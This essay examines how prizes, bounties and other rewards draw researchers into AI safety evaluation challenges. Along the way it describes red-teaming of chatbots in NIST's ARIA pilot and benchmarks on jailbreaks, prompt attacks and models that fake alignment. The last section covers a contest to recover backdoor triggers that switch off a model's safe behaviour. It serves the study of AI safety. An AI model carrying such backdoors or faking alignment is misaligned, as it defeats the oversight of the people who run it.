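# Attracting researchers to AI safety evaluation challenges: prizes, payment for data and other rewards

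## What these challenges ask of researchers and what they offer

AI safety evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how it fails and how much harm its failures could cause. The companies that build the systems do much of this work, and government institutes and universities do some of the rest. A challenge opens the work to outsiders. An organiser publishes a task, many people attempt it, and all attempts are scored by the same rules.

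In 1714 Britain offered a prize for a way to determine a ship's longitude at sea, and John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with his marine chronometer. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, use Harrison to argue for asking the public, since the best solver may be someone outside the established names of a field. They also report that none of the ten highest-ranked participants in a machine-learning contest on the Higgs boson was a particle physicist. In a tournament for forecasting programs that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, hobbyists built seven of the ten best. These cases show that people outside a field's establishment can do well, but why they enter depends on what the challenge asks of them and what they get back.

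### Roles and data

The *sponsor* of a challenge supplies the money. The *organiser* sets the task, the rules and the rewards. A *participant* is a person or team that enters to solve the task, and a *data contributor* supplies questions, test cases or measurements for others to use. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

Prizes can be a small part of a sponsor's costs. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter on running challenges, lists the costs of a 2020 contest on electricity networks that drew 300 participants. Design and scientific expertise cost €170,000, engineering €120,000 and data €70,000. Prizes, travel and the conference together cost €30,000, less than 8% of the total.

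Most of the data work goes into two collections. Participants develop their entries on the *shared dataset*, which is open to all of them on the same terms. The organiser keeps the *held-out test set* and uses it to score the entries. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024), in *Competition platforms*, call this arrangement the common task framework, which consists of public training data, enrolled competitors with one common task, and a referee who runs each entry on data that the competitors never see. The test set is kept secret because researchers who choose both the data and the measure for judging their own method tend to overrate it, even unintentionally. Stolovitzky and colleagues warn of this as the "self-assessment trap". Secrecy also matters with AI models because a published test item can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorisation.

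A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Orr and Kang (2024) add the condition that a community of researchers has adopted it. This condition matters a good deal to anyone thinking of building a benchmark, because one that nobody adopts brings its maker very little reward.

Ustyuzhanin and Carlens use "challenge" only for contests that end in a ranking by numerical score, and "competition" for those judged by a panel. Using "challenge" for both is more convenient in safety work, where some tasks have a scoring formula and others need a panel.

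### Five things an entrant can hand in

What the entrant hands in largely fixes how much work an entry takes, and also what the entrant still owns or can show afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three programmes, GenAI, ARIA and AITE, that between them illustrate a good part of the range. (In October 2026 NIST listed them as "Super Intelligence Challenge Problems", having earlier written simply "AI".)

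In some challenges, entrants submit a method, in the form of a program that performs the task. In the 2026 text challenge of NIST's *GenAI* programme, some teams build detectors that estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage and predict what share of the public would believe its main message. Other teams supply text generators, or the prompts that steer them, and succeed when the detectors fail to distinguish the resulting text from human writing.

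Some challenges ask researchers to do *red teaming*, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. In the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), human testers tried to make chatbots break stated limits. NIST (2025) used harmless limits as stand-ins. For example, testers tried to make a chatbot give away the plot of a television series rather than leak private or dangerous information. It was still hard to decide whether a limit had been broken. Across all the pilot's tests, before calibration, annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and answered "unable to determine" 111 times. Any organiser who pays for successful attacks has to settle such unclear cases. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews this pilot together with public exercises held at a 2024 conference and with a Singapore agency, and argues that many other countries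 could adopt the format.

Some challenges ask researchers for a new benchmark. In July, NIST launched AITE (Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation) and invited "data providers" to submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a meaningful task to perform on it (NIST, 2026). In return, NIST runs leading models on the data and reports the measurements. AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, and its first phase will take very few more. It also accepts models from their owners, who are then entering a method rather than a dataset. The contest platform Codabench also supports contests in which the organiser fixes the algorithms and participants contribute datasets. SafeBench, from the Center for AI Safety, offered cash prizes for new safety benchmarks.

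For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gathered hard questions from specialists in many fields. Someone with one good question could take part without building anything.

The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge asks researchers to predict how AI models will score on tests. Running every model on every test is expensive, and AIMS, a Stanford laboratory for AI measurement, opened the challenge in April 2026 to find out how much of that testing prediction could replace (AIMS, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open*, 2026). Under the current rules, given in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a participant submits a program that receives descriptions of an AI system and a test item and returns the probability that the system answered the item correctly. The program never runs the system on that item, but it may use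 the system's recorded results on other items from the same benchmark, starting with none and then 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31.

At each of these six stages the organisers compute a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Writing B₃ for the Brier score after three revealed results, and so on, the final score is

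0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

and lower is better. A program that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. In AIMS's illustration, a program whose error falls from 0.22 with no results to 0.09 with 31 ends at 0.140. Half the weight lies on predictions from three results or fewer, where a reliable forecast would save the most testing.

### Who pays when the work fails

A challenge is only one way to buy research, and the alternatives differ in who loses money if the work comes to nothing.

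With a *grant*, the funder pays for the work in advance, based on a proposal, and bears the loss if the work fails. A *contract* specifies what will be delivered and how the price is set. The contractor covers any overrun if the price is fixed, and the buyer covers it if the contract reimburses costs. Either way, the buyer risks having ordered the wrong thing. Tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which Stolovitzky and colleagues class as labour-focused crowdsourcing, are small contracts, each with its own small payment.

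A *prize* is a reward promised in advance for the best entries or for reaching a stated goal. It puts most of the risk on participants, since those who lose have worked without pay. The sponsor of a best-entry prize may still have to pay for a poor winner, but the sponsor of a prize for a stated goal pays nothing until somebody reaches it. The 2020 electricity contest had 300 participants and €30,000 for prizes, travel and the conference. If each participant worked one 40-hour week (an assumption, since Richard and colleagues give no hours), the money came to €2.50 for each of the 12,000 hours worked.

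A *bounty* is a standing offer to pay for each valid finding of a stated kind. As with a prize, searchers who find nothing earn nothing, but those with a valid finding don't have to beat every other searcher to be paid. The sponsor can't know the total cost in advance because it depends on how many valid findings come in.

Grants and contracts also require the funder to choose people before seeing their work. Prizes and bounties don't, so outsiders like Harrison can enter. But outsiders have to finance their own work, so they usually need a reason to take part beyond the expected cash.

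### What participants get

Richard and colleagues list what participants can gain from a challenge. They learn the method and how to work with others. They also work on a live scientific question and compare their approach with the best available. In some fields, taking part is close to an obligation. The protein-structure contest CASP has such standing that specialists need to appear there for their methods to gain formal recognition. Participants also get access to data that the organisers have already collected and cleaned, and that would be costly to produce. Awards range from a book to a million dollars or a job. Challenges also offer visibility and a route to recruitment, since employers use them to find and assess candidates, and organisers can offer authorship of a joint paper or a conference talk.

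The list rests mainly on the experience of people who run challenges, and it doesn't measure how much each reward matters relative to the others. Richard and colleagues expect large awards to attract more people, depending on the setting and the problem. In a later revision of the chapter, they advise organisers to consider feedback and non-monetary recognition as well. Codabench's 2025 figures give some rough support for this advice. It reported $269,000 in prize money for the year, while daily submissions rose from about 500 to over 1,000, which works out to around a dollar per submission. Many submissions are repeat attempts by the same team, so the prize money per person was higher, but it can hardly have motivated most of that activity.

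Stanford's challenge appears to offer only non-cash rewards, since its rules name no cash prize. Under the first timetable, entries were due in August, and top participants would be invited to present at a San Francisco workshop on 9 October. AIMS's *AI Measurement Science* workshop also promised a Best Competition Paper award. The contest has since joined the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives the new closing date as 20 November 2026. The reward is now one of five talks or a place in a poster session in Sydney. To be considered, a team must write a technical report and release its code. The organisers also give credit for contributions to the shared data.

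NIST offers participants mostly information. Companies that submit a system to ARIA learn how it performs, often alongside others under the same conditions, and usually meet at a closed workshop afterwards (NIST, 2024). They can stay anonymous in the published results. Turnout for the pilot was modest, with five organisations and seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). There was no paid round for comparison, so we don't know whether cash would have attracted more.

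### When entering is worth the cost

*Entry cost* is what a participant gives up to take part: time, computing, and the value of the best alternative work. Richard and colleagues point out that organisers influence it through the clarity of the rules, the size of the dataset and the computing a method needs. In Stanford's challenge, registration is free and the platform runs the submitted programs, but participants supply their own computing while developing them.

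A researcher enters if the chance of winning times the prize, plus the non-cash rewards, is at least the entry cost. In symbols,

p × V + N ≥ C

where p is the chance of winning, V the prize, N the value of the non-cash rewards and C the entry cost. The formula treats a 4% chance of $50,000 as worth exactly $2,000, which is a simplification, since some people dislike gambles and others enjoy them. Suppose there is a single prize of $50,000 and two people are considering it. All the numbers are made up.

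| | Doctoral student | Salaried specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 4% | 10% |
| Expected prize (p × V) | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Non-cash rewards (N) | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Time | 200 hours at $25 | 100 hours at $150 |
| Computing | $500 | $500 |
| Entry cost (C) | $5,500 | $15,500 |
| Expected gain (p × V + N − C) | +$1,500 | −$9,000 |

The student enters but the specialist does not, although the specialist is more than twice as likely to win and needs half the time. A paper and a line on a CV are worth far more to someone at the start of a career, and an hour of the specialist's time costs six times as much. Free computing would save the specialist only $500. If the odds stayed fixed, the prize would have to reach $140,000 before the specialist entered. In practice, a larger prize would attract more entrants and lower everyone's chance of winning, so economists model entry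 to a contest as an equilibrium.

According to NIST, individuals may enter a GenAI challenge only on behalf of a legally registered organisation, so unaffiliated hobbyists cannot take part, whether or not the rewards would justify the effort.

Safety work tends to reduce two of the terms. The first, which the simple formula omits, is the *winner's commercial payoff* (W), meaning what a winner can earn afterwards by selling the winning work or a product built on it. With W included, the condition becomes p × (V + W) + N ≥ C. In safety work, W is often close to zero because a list of faults in one company's model has perhaps one buyer, and a safety benchmark is most useful when everyone can run it for free. A better forecasting method, by contrast, may have buyers in many industries.

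The other is publication, which is a large part of N for anyone building an academic career. Researchers can lose it when an organiser withholds results for security reasons. If the paper accounts for $4,000 of the student's $5,000 in non-cash rewards, any prize above $12,500 is enough to attract the student when publication is allowed, but at the same odds the prize has to exceed $112,500 when it isn't.

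## How a prize changes entry and effort

The participation condition takes the chance of winning as given. Economists work out how a prize changes entry and effort together by looking for an equilibrium, in which no participant could do better by changing their own effort while the others' effort stays the same.

### The Tullock contest

The simplest model of this kind is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. In the general form given in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), participants turn effort into output, and each participant's chance of winning equals their share of the total output. The version below assumes that all participants are alike and measures effort in dollars, so someone who makes a tenth of the total effort has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

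Suppose n people compete for a prize V. One of them spends x on the work and the others together spend Y. That person's expected gain is

V × x / (x + Y) − x

An extra dollar of effort raises the expected prize by V × Y / (x + Y)². It is worth spending as long as it brings in more than a dollar, so the person stops where

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

Identical participants all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so Y = (n − 1)x and total effort is nx. Putting these into the equation gives V(n − 1)x / (n²x²) = 1, and therefore

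x = V(n − 1)/n²

When n participants compete for a prize of V, each puts in effort worth V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. Each expects V/n in prize money, which leaves an expected net gain of V/n².

Two participants therefore put in effort worth half the prize in total, ten put in 90% of its value and a hundred put in 99%. After the first few entrants, each new one adds little to the total, mostly because the others cut back.

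To find out how many people enter, the model splits the entry cost in two. Everyone who takes part has to pay a fixed amount F, for instance to study the rules and set up the software. The effort x comes on top, and each person chooses it. People keep entering as long as the net gain V/n² covers F, which means until n is about

√(V/F)

With a prize of $100,000 and a fixed cost of $1,000 per entrant, this gives ten entrants, who each put in $9,000 of effort. Their effort and fixed costs add up to the full $100,000 prize, so on average they earn no more than their time and money were worth elsewhere.

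### What a doubled prize buys

If the sponsor doubles the prize to $200,000, the formula gives 14.1 entrants (14 in whole numbers), an increase of only 41%. Entry has an elasticity of one half with respect to the prize, so 1% more prize money brings about 0.5% more entrants. The sponsor would have to quadruple the prize to double the number of entrants.

The fixed cost affects entry as much as the prize does, but in the opposite direction. The last column of the table shows what happens if the organiser keeps the prize the same and pays half of each entrant's fixed cost.

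| | Original contest | Prize doubled | Fixed cost halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Fixed cost per entrant | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Entrants | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Effort per entrant | $9,000 | $13,265 | $6,633 |
| Total effort | $90,000 | $185,714 | $92,857 |

Doubling the prize costs the sponsor another $100,000, while paying $500 to each of 14 entrants costs $7,000. Both produce a field of 14, but the larger prize also doubles the total effort, while the subsidy barely changes it. So the subsidy is a bargain if the organiser wants more entrants rather than more work. In practice, some people would take the $500 and do nothing, which the model rules out.

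Non-cash rewards that every entrant receives, such as access to data, have the same effect as a subsidy. If taking part were worth $750 to each person regardless of the result, the net fixed cost would be $250 and 20 people would enter. With a prize alone, the sponsor would have to offer $400,000 to attract as many.

The rule that a participant's chance of winning equals their share of the effort holds exactly for one common kind of work, which Terwiesch and Xu (2008) call a trial-and-error project in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*. Participants run experiments whose results they can't predict, and each submits their best one. If every experiment is equally likely to turn out best, someone who ran 90 of the 900 experiments in a contest has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Terwiesch and Xu arrive at the same effort formula and the same square root for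 the number of entrants. Much red teaming is trial and error in this sense, since testers often can't tell in advance which attempt will make a system fail.

### Participants who value winning differently

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for participants who place different values on winning, whether they care about the money, skill points or reputation. Small differences in these values matter a lot. If ten participants each value a win at $100,000, they together spend $90,000 worth of effort. An eleventh person's first dollar of effort then gives them roughly a 1-in-90,000 chance of winning, so it is worth spending only if they value the win at more than $90,000. Someone who values it at $85,000 would spend nothing, even if entry were free. A researcher whose employer forbids publication could easily value the win at $15,000 less than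 the others do.

Differences in cost have the same effect. Someone whose costs are 20% higher than the others' for the same output acts like someone who values the prize at about $83,000, and also stays out. To enter, salaried specialists therefore need to be better than the other participants by at least roughly the same percentage as their time is more expensive.

### Whether more entrants produce a better winner

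For a long time, economic theorists usually advised keeping contests small, because more rivals mean a lower chance of winning and less effort from each participant. In some models, the ideal number of participants is two. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) also finds that an organiser who wants the highest possible effort from the best participant should admit two people and give the winner the whole prize. But this result assumes that one of the two is the most able person in the whole pool, and an organiser who could identify that person beforehand would have little need for a public challenge.

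Terwiesch and Xu object that organisers usually want a good solution, which takes more than effort. In their model, the quality of an entry also depends on the participant's expertise and on luck. They also distinguish between organisers who need one excellent entry and those who need a high average. A research department would rather have a hundred bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 101 good ones, while a sales manager would rather have a team of consistently good salespeople.

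The benefit of having more entrants depends on the task. In trial-and-error work, more entrants run more experiments overall, even though each runs fewer. If an experiment costs $100 and the prize is $100,000, two entrants run 500 experiments in total and ten run 900. The best result from 900 experiments is likely to be better than the best from 500, so the organiser gains, but not by much.

Terwiesch and Xu use the term *ideation projects* for tasks where each participant submits one idea and can't foresee how the organiser will judge it. In their model of these projects, effort adds θ times its natural logarithm to an entry's quality, where θ measures the return on effort, and luck adds a random amount whose spread is measured by μ. Doubling an already large field roughly halves everyone's effort, which lowers the quality of each entry by about θ × ln 2. It also gives the organiser twice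 as many draws, which raises the expected quality of the best one by μ × ln 2. The larger field is therefore expected to produce a better top entry if μ is greater than θ, meaning luck matters more than effort. Participants in a large field can cover their entry costs only under the same condition, which helps explain why Terwiesch and Xu find open entry always best for such projects when only the top entry counts.

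Their third type is the *expertise-based project*, such as adapting an existing process to a new site, where the method is known and the participants differ in how much they know. They argued that in these contests, too, every participant works less as rivals join. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found a mistake in the derivation. The effort formula in the original paper can't be an equilibrium, and the corrected one contains a second force. For participants who differ in productivity, effort is proportional to

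(chance of winning) × (expected productivity of the runner-up, if one wins)

and inversely proportional to one's own productivity. An additional rival lowers the chance of winning, but raises the expected standard of the runner-up. People in the middle of the field mainly notice the lower chance. The best participants were likely to win anyway, and now they have to stay ahead of a stronger second place.

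A made-up case shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose productivity is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the prize is $100,000. Körpeoğlu and Cho's formula then gives these amounts of effort:

| Participant's position in the population | 5 participants | 10 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Middle (50th percentile) | $5,000 | $176 |
| 90th percentile | $52,488 | $34,868 |
| Very top | $80,000 | $90,000 |

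The most productive person possible is certain to win whether the contest has five participants or ten. But the runner-up will on average be 80% as productive with five participants and 90% with ten, so the top person has to do more in the larger contest. Only about the top 2% of people work harder when the field is larger. Since one of them may well win, the organiser can gain even though nearly everybody else does less.

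The correction makes open entry the better choice more often than Terwiesch and Xu thought. They had shown that it benefits the organiser of an expertise-based contest when the spread of expertise is at least half the return on effort. In one of Körpeoğlu and Cho's examples, the spread is only 0.3 times the return, and every added participant still benefits the organiser. Körpeoğlu and Cho also report that when expertise gives a head start rather than a higher speed, a participant who is far ahead may put in less effort than the others, confident of still winning.

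Crowding can also lower the quality of submissions. *Search Contests* (2026) considers participants who can pay to search again if they don't like what they have found. As the number of entrants multiplied by the cost of one search approaches the total prize money, participants stop being selective and submit whatever they find. With a prize of $100,000 and searches at $1,000 each, this would happen as the number of entrants approached 100. The paper finds that participants remain selective in large contests only if searching is free.

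### Evidence from programming contests

The best evidence on these questions comes from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular algorithm contests, several hundred people had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of no more than 20, and each person competed against the others in the same room for rank and any cash. Automated tests scored the programs, with more points for faster solutions. Because many rooms worked on the same problems at once, researchers could compare smaller and larger groups.

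*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses records from 2001 to 2007 for the more skilled of TopCoder's two divisions. The records cover 9,661 contests, each with one room of people working on one of 645 problems. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, and the number varied because participants didn't divide evenly into groups of 20 and some who had registered didn't show up. The study compares rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusts for participants' skill ratings.

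Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283, so going from 15 people to 20 would lower it by about 8%. The highest score fell by only 0.9 points per added competitor, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People performed worse with more rivals, but the larger number of attempts roughly offset the effect on the highest score.

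The average over all problems combines two kinds with different results. TopCoder classified its problems by 16 fields of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory. About half the problems belonged to a single field and could be solved in a fairly standard way. The others combined several fields, and how to approach them was much less clear. Boudreau and colleagues used the number of fields as a measure of uncertainty.

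| Change in score per added competitor | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

On standard problems, adding competitors lowered both the average score and the best score. On uncertain problems, it lowered the average much less and slightly raised the best score. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The 2.2-point rise in the best score is less certain, because it is the sum of two estimates and is smaller than the standard error of either. It is therefore safer to conclude that more competitors don't lower the best score on uncertain problems than that they raise it.

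The measure of uncertainty is also open to question, because the study can't fully separate uncertainty from difficulty. In one single-field problem, 82% of 264 submissions were correct. In one that combined three fields, 338 people opened the problem and 47 solved it. The second problem was plainly harder as well as less certain.

Cash made little difference in TopCoder's algorithm contests. Only about a third offered any, and TopCoder's managers told the researchers that performance was much the same with or without it. In the contests without prizes, each added competitor lowered the average by 5.7 points, close to the overall figure. Participants were competing for public ratings, which some employers used in hiring, and many simply wanted to win. However, these were short contests on a platform whose ratings were already valued, while a new safety challenge that asks for three months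 of work has no such reputation to offer at first.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied how individuals responded in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes from 2005 to 2007, using 14,042 results from 2,775 contestants. For ordinary business records, these come unusually close to an experiment. TopCoder assigned contestants to rooms at random during this period and opened as few rooms as it could without exceeding 20 people in any of them, so the size of a room depended largely on the remainder after dividing the day's attendance by 20.

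When the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19, the least skilled people performed about the same, those in the middle did worse, and the most skilled did better. Körpeoğlu and Cho's correction predicts this pattern, and an earlier model by the economists Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela also implies it. Only about 5% of the observations came from people skilled enough to do better with more competitors.

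The researchers then fitted the Moldovanu–Sela model to the data and simulated other contest designs. Enlarging a room from 14 people to 25 lowered the mean score by 41 points and raised the expected maximum by 386. If the prize also grew in proportion to the number of people, the mean rose by 113 points and the expected maximum by 1,096. These simulations extend well beyond the observed range of 15 to 20 people, and the predictions for the highest scores are based on few observations.

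They are also hard to reconcile with the 2011 study, where the highest score barely changed. Some of the gap may arise because the earlier study used scores on single problems and included many contests without prizes, whereas the later one added up scores on three problems and used only contests with cash prizes. I am inclined to trust the direction of the skill effect more than the size of the simulated gains.

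Both studies varied the number of rivals among people who had already committed to a fixed 75 minutes, so they don't show how many more people would enter for a larger prize, or how many more weeks entrants would work.

### One large prize or several smaller ones

An organiser with $100,000 to give away could pay it all to the winner or, for example, pay $70,000 to the winner and $30,000 to the runner-up. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, worked out which choice produces more effort when participants differ in ability and know only their own. A single prize is best if each extra hour of work is no more burdensome than the one before, but several prizes may be better if later hours become more burdensome.

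A second prize gives middling participants, who have little hope of coming first, something to work for. But it weakens the incentive for the strongest participants, because coming second now pays $30,000 and first place pays only $40,000 more. In the made-up contest with ten participants, where every unit of effort costs the same, splitting the prize this way cuts the strongest participant's effort from $90,000 to $60,000, while effort at the 80th percentile rises from about $12,100 to $16,100. Expected total effort falls from $90,000 to about $86,700, with the largest drop among the people most likely to produce the best entry.

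The result can change when each extra hour is harder to give up than the last. A researcher with a job may easily give up a few free evenings, but must then give up weekends and finally paid work. The strongest participants already work long hours, so a bigger first prize adds little to their effort. The same money can draw more effort from weaker participants, whose next hours are easier to give up.

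Terwiesch and Xu compare one prize with two for each of their project types. They find that the whole sum should go to the winner in ideation and trial-and-error projects, but that the better choice in expertise-based projects depends on how expertise is distributed. All these results assume that participants care only about the average payoff. People who dislike risk will value a good chance of a modest prize more than these models assume, which is an argument for splitting the money, particularly when an entry takes months of unpaid work.

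Rewards for lower places need not be in cash. TopCoder paid only the top two in each room, but the model that Boudreau and colleagues fitted to the 755 contests also showed a clear reward for reaching tenth place, presumably in status and ratings. The model also implied that people would make some effort even with no reward for rank. An organiser who publishes a full ranking may therefore be able to put all the cash into one prize and still motivate competitors in the middle of the field.

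An organiser can also divide the money between separate contests for different skill levels. In the TopCoder simulations, splitting competitors into two divisions and moving most of the prize money to the upper one raised that division's expected top score by about 1,226 points. Getting the same gain from larger prizes alone would have taken over 66% more money. The top score in the lower division fell by about 330 points, which matters if the organiser also wants to train newcomers.

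### Well-defined tasks and unknown failures

The right number of entrants depends more on whether people know how to approach the task than on whether the organiser can score it precisely. Every TopCoder problem had automatic scoring, including those that nobody knew how to begin. Stanford's challenge on predicting test results also has an exact scoring formula, but the best forecasting method is unknown, so a large and varied group of entrants makes sense.

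Competent people would all convert an existing safety benchmark to a new format in much the same way. For such work, the evidence from problems that draw on a single field suggests that extra competitors would make even the best result worse. A contest is therefore better with few competitors and one substantial prize. A contract may be better still, because the organiser avoids paying, through the prize, for ten people to do the same job.

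Searching for unknown failures in an AI system lies at the other extreme. Nobody knows where the failures are or which kind of expertise will reveal them, so the organiser benefits from entrants who look in different places. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study of 166 scientific problems posted on InnoCentive, a commercial contest platform, which linked success to attracting specialists with diverse scientific interests. Making entry easier is likely to increase variety more than offering a larger first prize. But the number of entrants can overstate that variety, because fifty teams that all begin with the same published tools will carry out far fewer than fifty independent searches.

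Most contest models also fit badly because they are about obtaining one excellent entry, whereas a safety organiser wants to hear about every serious failure. Finding a different fault is useful even if another participant has found a worse one. This favours paying for each distinct finding, as a bounty does, over giving the whole prize to the top-ranked participant.

Searchers may also be looking for something that doesn't exist. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) study people of differing ability who look for a single object, such as a software vulnerability. Offering a single prize gives the best chance that somebody finds it, but isn't always best for the organiser once cost is considered. Even an unlimited crowd may fail to find the object, and inviting more people can sometimes lower the chance of success.

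Even if anyone can enter, a prize may attract too few people to find a fault reliably. Suppose a fault carries a reward of $10,000, a search costs $500, and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If several people find it, one of them is chosen at random to receive the money. When everyone knows that the fault exists, 16 people can search without expecting a loss, but there is still a 19% chance that they all miss it. A seventeenth searcher would push each person's expected reward below $500. If people think there is only a 50% chance that the fault exists, one searcher would expect to break even, and a second would make both expect a loss. A single searcher has a 90% chance of missing the fault if it exists. An unclaimed reward is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, because it may only mean that few people thought the search was worthwhile.

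*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) examines a remedy in which the organiser also plants faults and pays people for finding them. In the example, suppose the organiser announces that it has planted one fault, as hard to find as the real one would be, with its own $10,000 reward. The same search can turn up either fault, so 28 people would find it worthwhile, and the chance of missing a real fault would drop to about 5%. Raising the reward for the real fault to $30,000 instead would attract as many searchers at the same expected cost, but with the planted fault the organiser never has to pay more than $20,000.

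## Prize rules and help with entry costs in safety contests

The organiser of a real safety contest has to write rules for deciding which entry is best, whereas in most contest models the organiser can already tell. Participants then work to those rules. They may tune an entry to the measure instead of the goal behind it, hold a finding back until it pays better, or spend weeks on something that others have already found. Somebody also has to judge the entries, often for free.

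### A panel chooses the winners

When no formula can score the work, an organiser can ask experts to choose the winners. SafeBench, the contest for new safety benchmarks, did this. It ran from March 2024 to April 2025 with funding from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

The Center for AI Safety accepted benchmarks in four categories: robustness (whether systems stay reliable under attack or in unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (whether models pursue human values that are hard to specify) and the use of machine learning against wider risks. Entries had to clearly distinguish safety from general capability, because otherwise a developer could improve a "safety" score just by building a more powerful model.

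The Center for AI Safety named four judges: Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Mark Greaves of AI2050, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and its own Dan Hendrycks. They considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the measurements were to evaluate. In *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the center reported receiving nearly a hundred entries, and eight won.

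| Benchmark | What it tests | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Skill at 40 professional-level security exercises | $50,000 |
| AgentDojo | Whether AI agents that use tools can withstand attacks through untrusted data | $50,000 |
| BackdoorLLM | Vulnerability of language models to hidden triggers | $50,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Ability to exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications | $20,000 |
| JailBreakV | Whether attacks on text models also work on models that accept images | $20,000 |
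| Poser | Methods for detecting, from a model's internals, that it only pretends to be aligned | $20,000 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | What a model knows about itself and its situation | $20,000 |
| BioLP-bench | Ability to find and correct errors in biological laboratory protocols | $20,000 |

An average entry therefore had about an 8% chance of a prize and an expected reward of about $2,500, which is very little for building a benchmark. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) lists contributions from 27 people. An equal split of the $50,000 would have given each about $1,850.

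Cybench already had grant funding, so it didn't depend on the prize. Zhang and colleagues thank the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for its support, and Open Philanthropy counts Cybench among the results of a call for proposals that it opened in November 2023, four months before SafeBench began. AgentDojo, which Invariant Labs developed with the university ETH Zurich, had already appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. In at least these two cases, the prize money looks more like recognition than funding, although the chance of a prize may still have influenced both benchmarks, since they came out after SafeBench opened.

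Benchmarks published before the SafeBench contest opened were ineligible, but those published afterwards could still enter, so teams had no reason to delay publishing finished work. If the organiser had accepted only unpublished work, a team that finished early might have withheld a useful benchmark for up to eleven months.

Tuning entries to the judges' tastes is harder to prevent. Delaney warns in *AI safety prizes* that participants who can guess what a panel likes will put their effort into looking good. SafeBench's published reasons for its awards would have been a poor guide for them. The Center for AI Safety said the three top benchmarks stood out because they applied to the most advanced models, were relevant to current problems and used large datasets. Yet Cybench, one of the three, consists of 40 tasks, while JailBreakV, with 28,000 text and image inputs, received one of the smaller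 prizes.

Judging takes a lot of expert time even at this scale. If each of the four judges spent an hour on each entry, the panel worked a combined total of almost 400 hours.

### A formula ranks the entries

Scoring entries with a formula is easy, but only if the organiser can express the goal as a number. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on backdoors in language models. Such a backdoor is a secret string of characters that switches off a model's safe behaviour when someone adds it to a request. The organisers trained five copies of a model, planted a different backdoor in each, and challenged participants to find them.

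Each team submitted one string per model. The organisers added the strings to 2,300 questions they had kept private, and a separate model rated how safe the answers were. A team's final score was the sum of its average ratings for the five models, so a lower score meant more harmful answers and, presumably, strings closer to the planted ones. The top three teams received $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

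| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| The planted backdoors themselves | −37.7 |
| First place | −33.4 |
| Second place | −29.7 |
| Third place | −20.4 |
| No string added | 12.0 |
| Last of the 12 valid entries | 12.7 |

The organisers had foreseen some ways of scoring well without finding anything. For instance, the rules didn't allow a string to contain its own instructions or to make a model give the same harmful reply to every question.

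Even so, a high score did not always mean that a team had found the planted backdoor. On one of the five models, the winning team's string produced more harmful answers than the planted backdoor did, although the two had nothing in common. The runner-up recovered that model's backdoor exactly, and recovered another model's except for the final punctuation mark. An organiser who cared mainly about identifying the planted string might have put the runner-up first.

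The contest set-up also gave participants help that they wouldn't have in practice. Both top teams relied on comparing the five models, which all came from the same original. Someone checking a real model for backdoors is unlikely to have several closely related models to compare it with, so Rando and colleagues ask for further research on methods that don't need such comparisons. A ranked prize tends to lead participants to use whatever works under the contest's conditions, and the organiser learns afterwards which of those conditions mattered.

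A month before the deadline, the organisers offered to score preliminary entries without affecting the final result. They received three, two of them invalid and none from a winning team. One likely reason for the low number is that teams could already estimate their own scores, since the rating model and evaluation code were public. A ranked prize also doesn't reward teams for showing their progress early.

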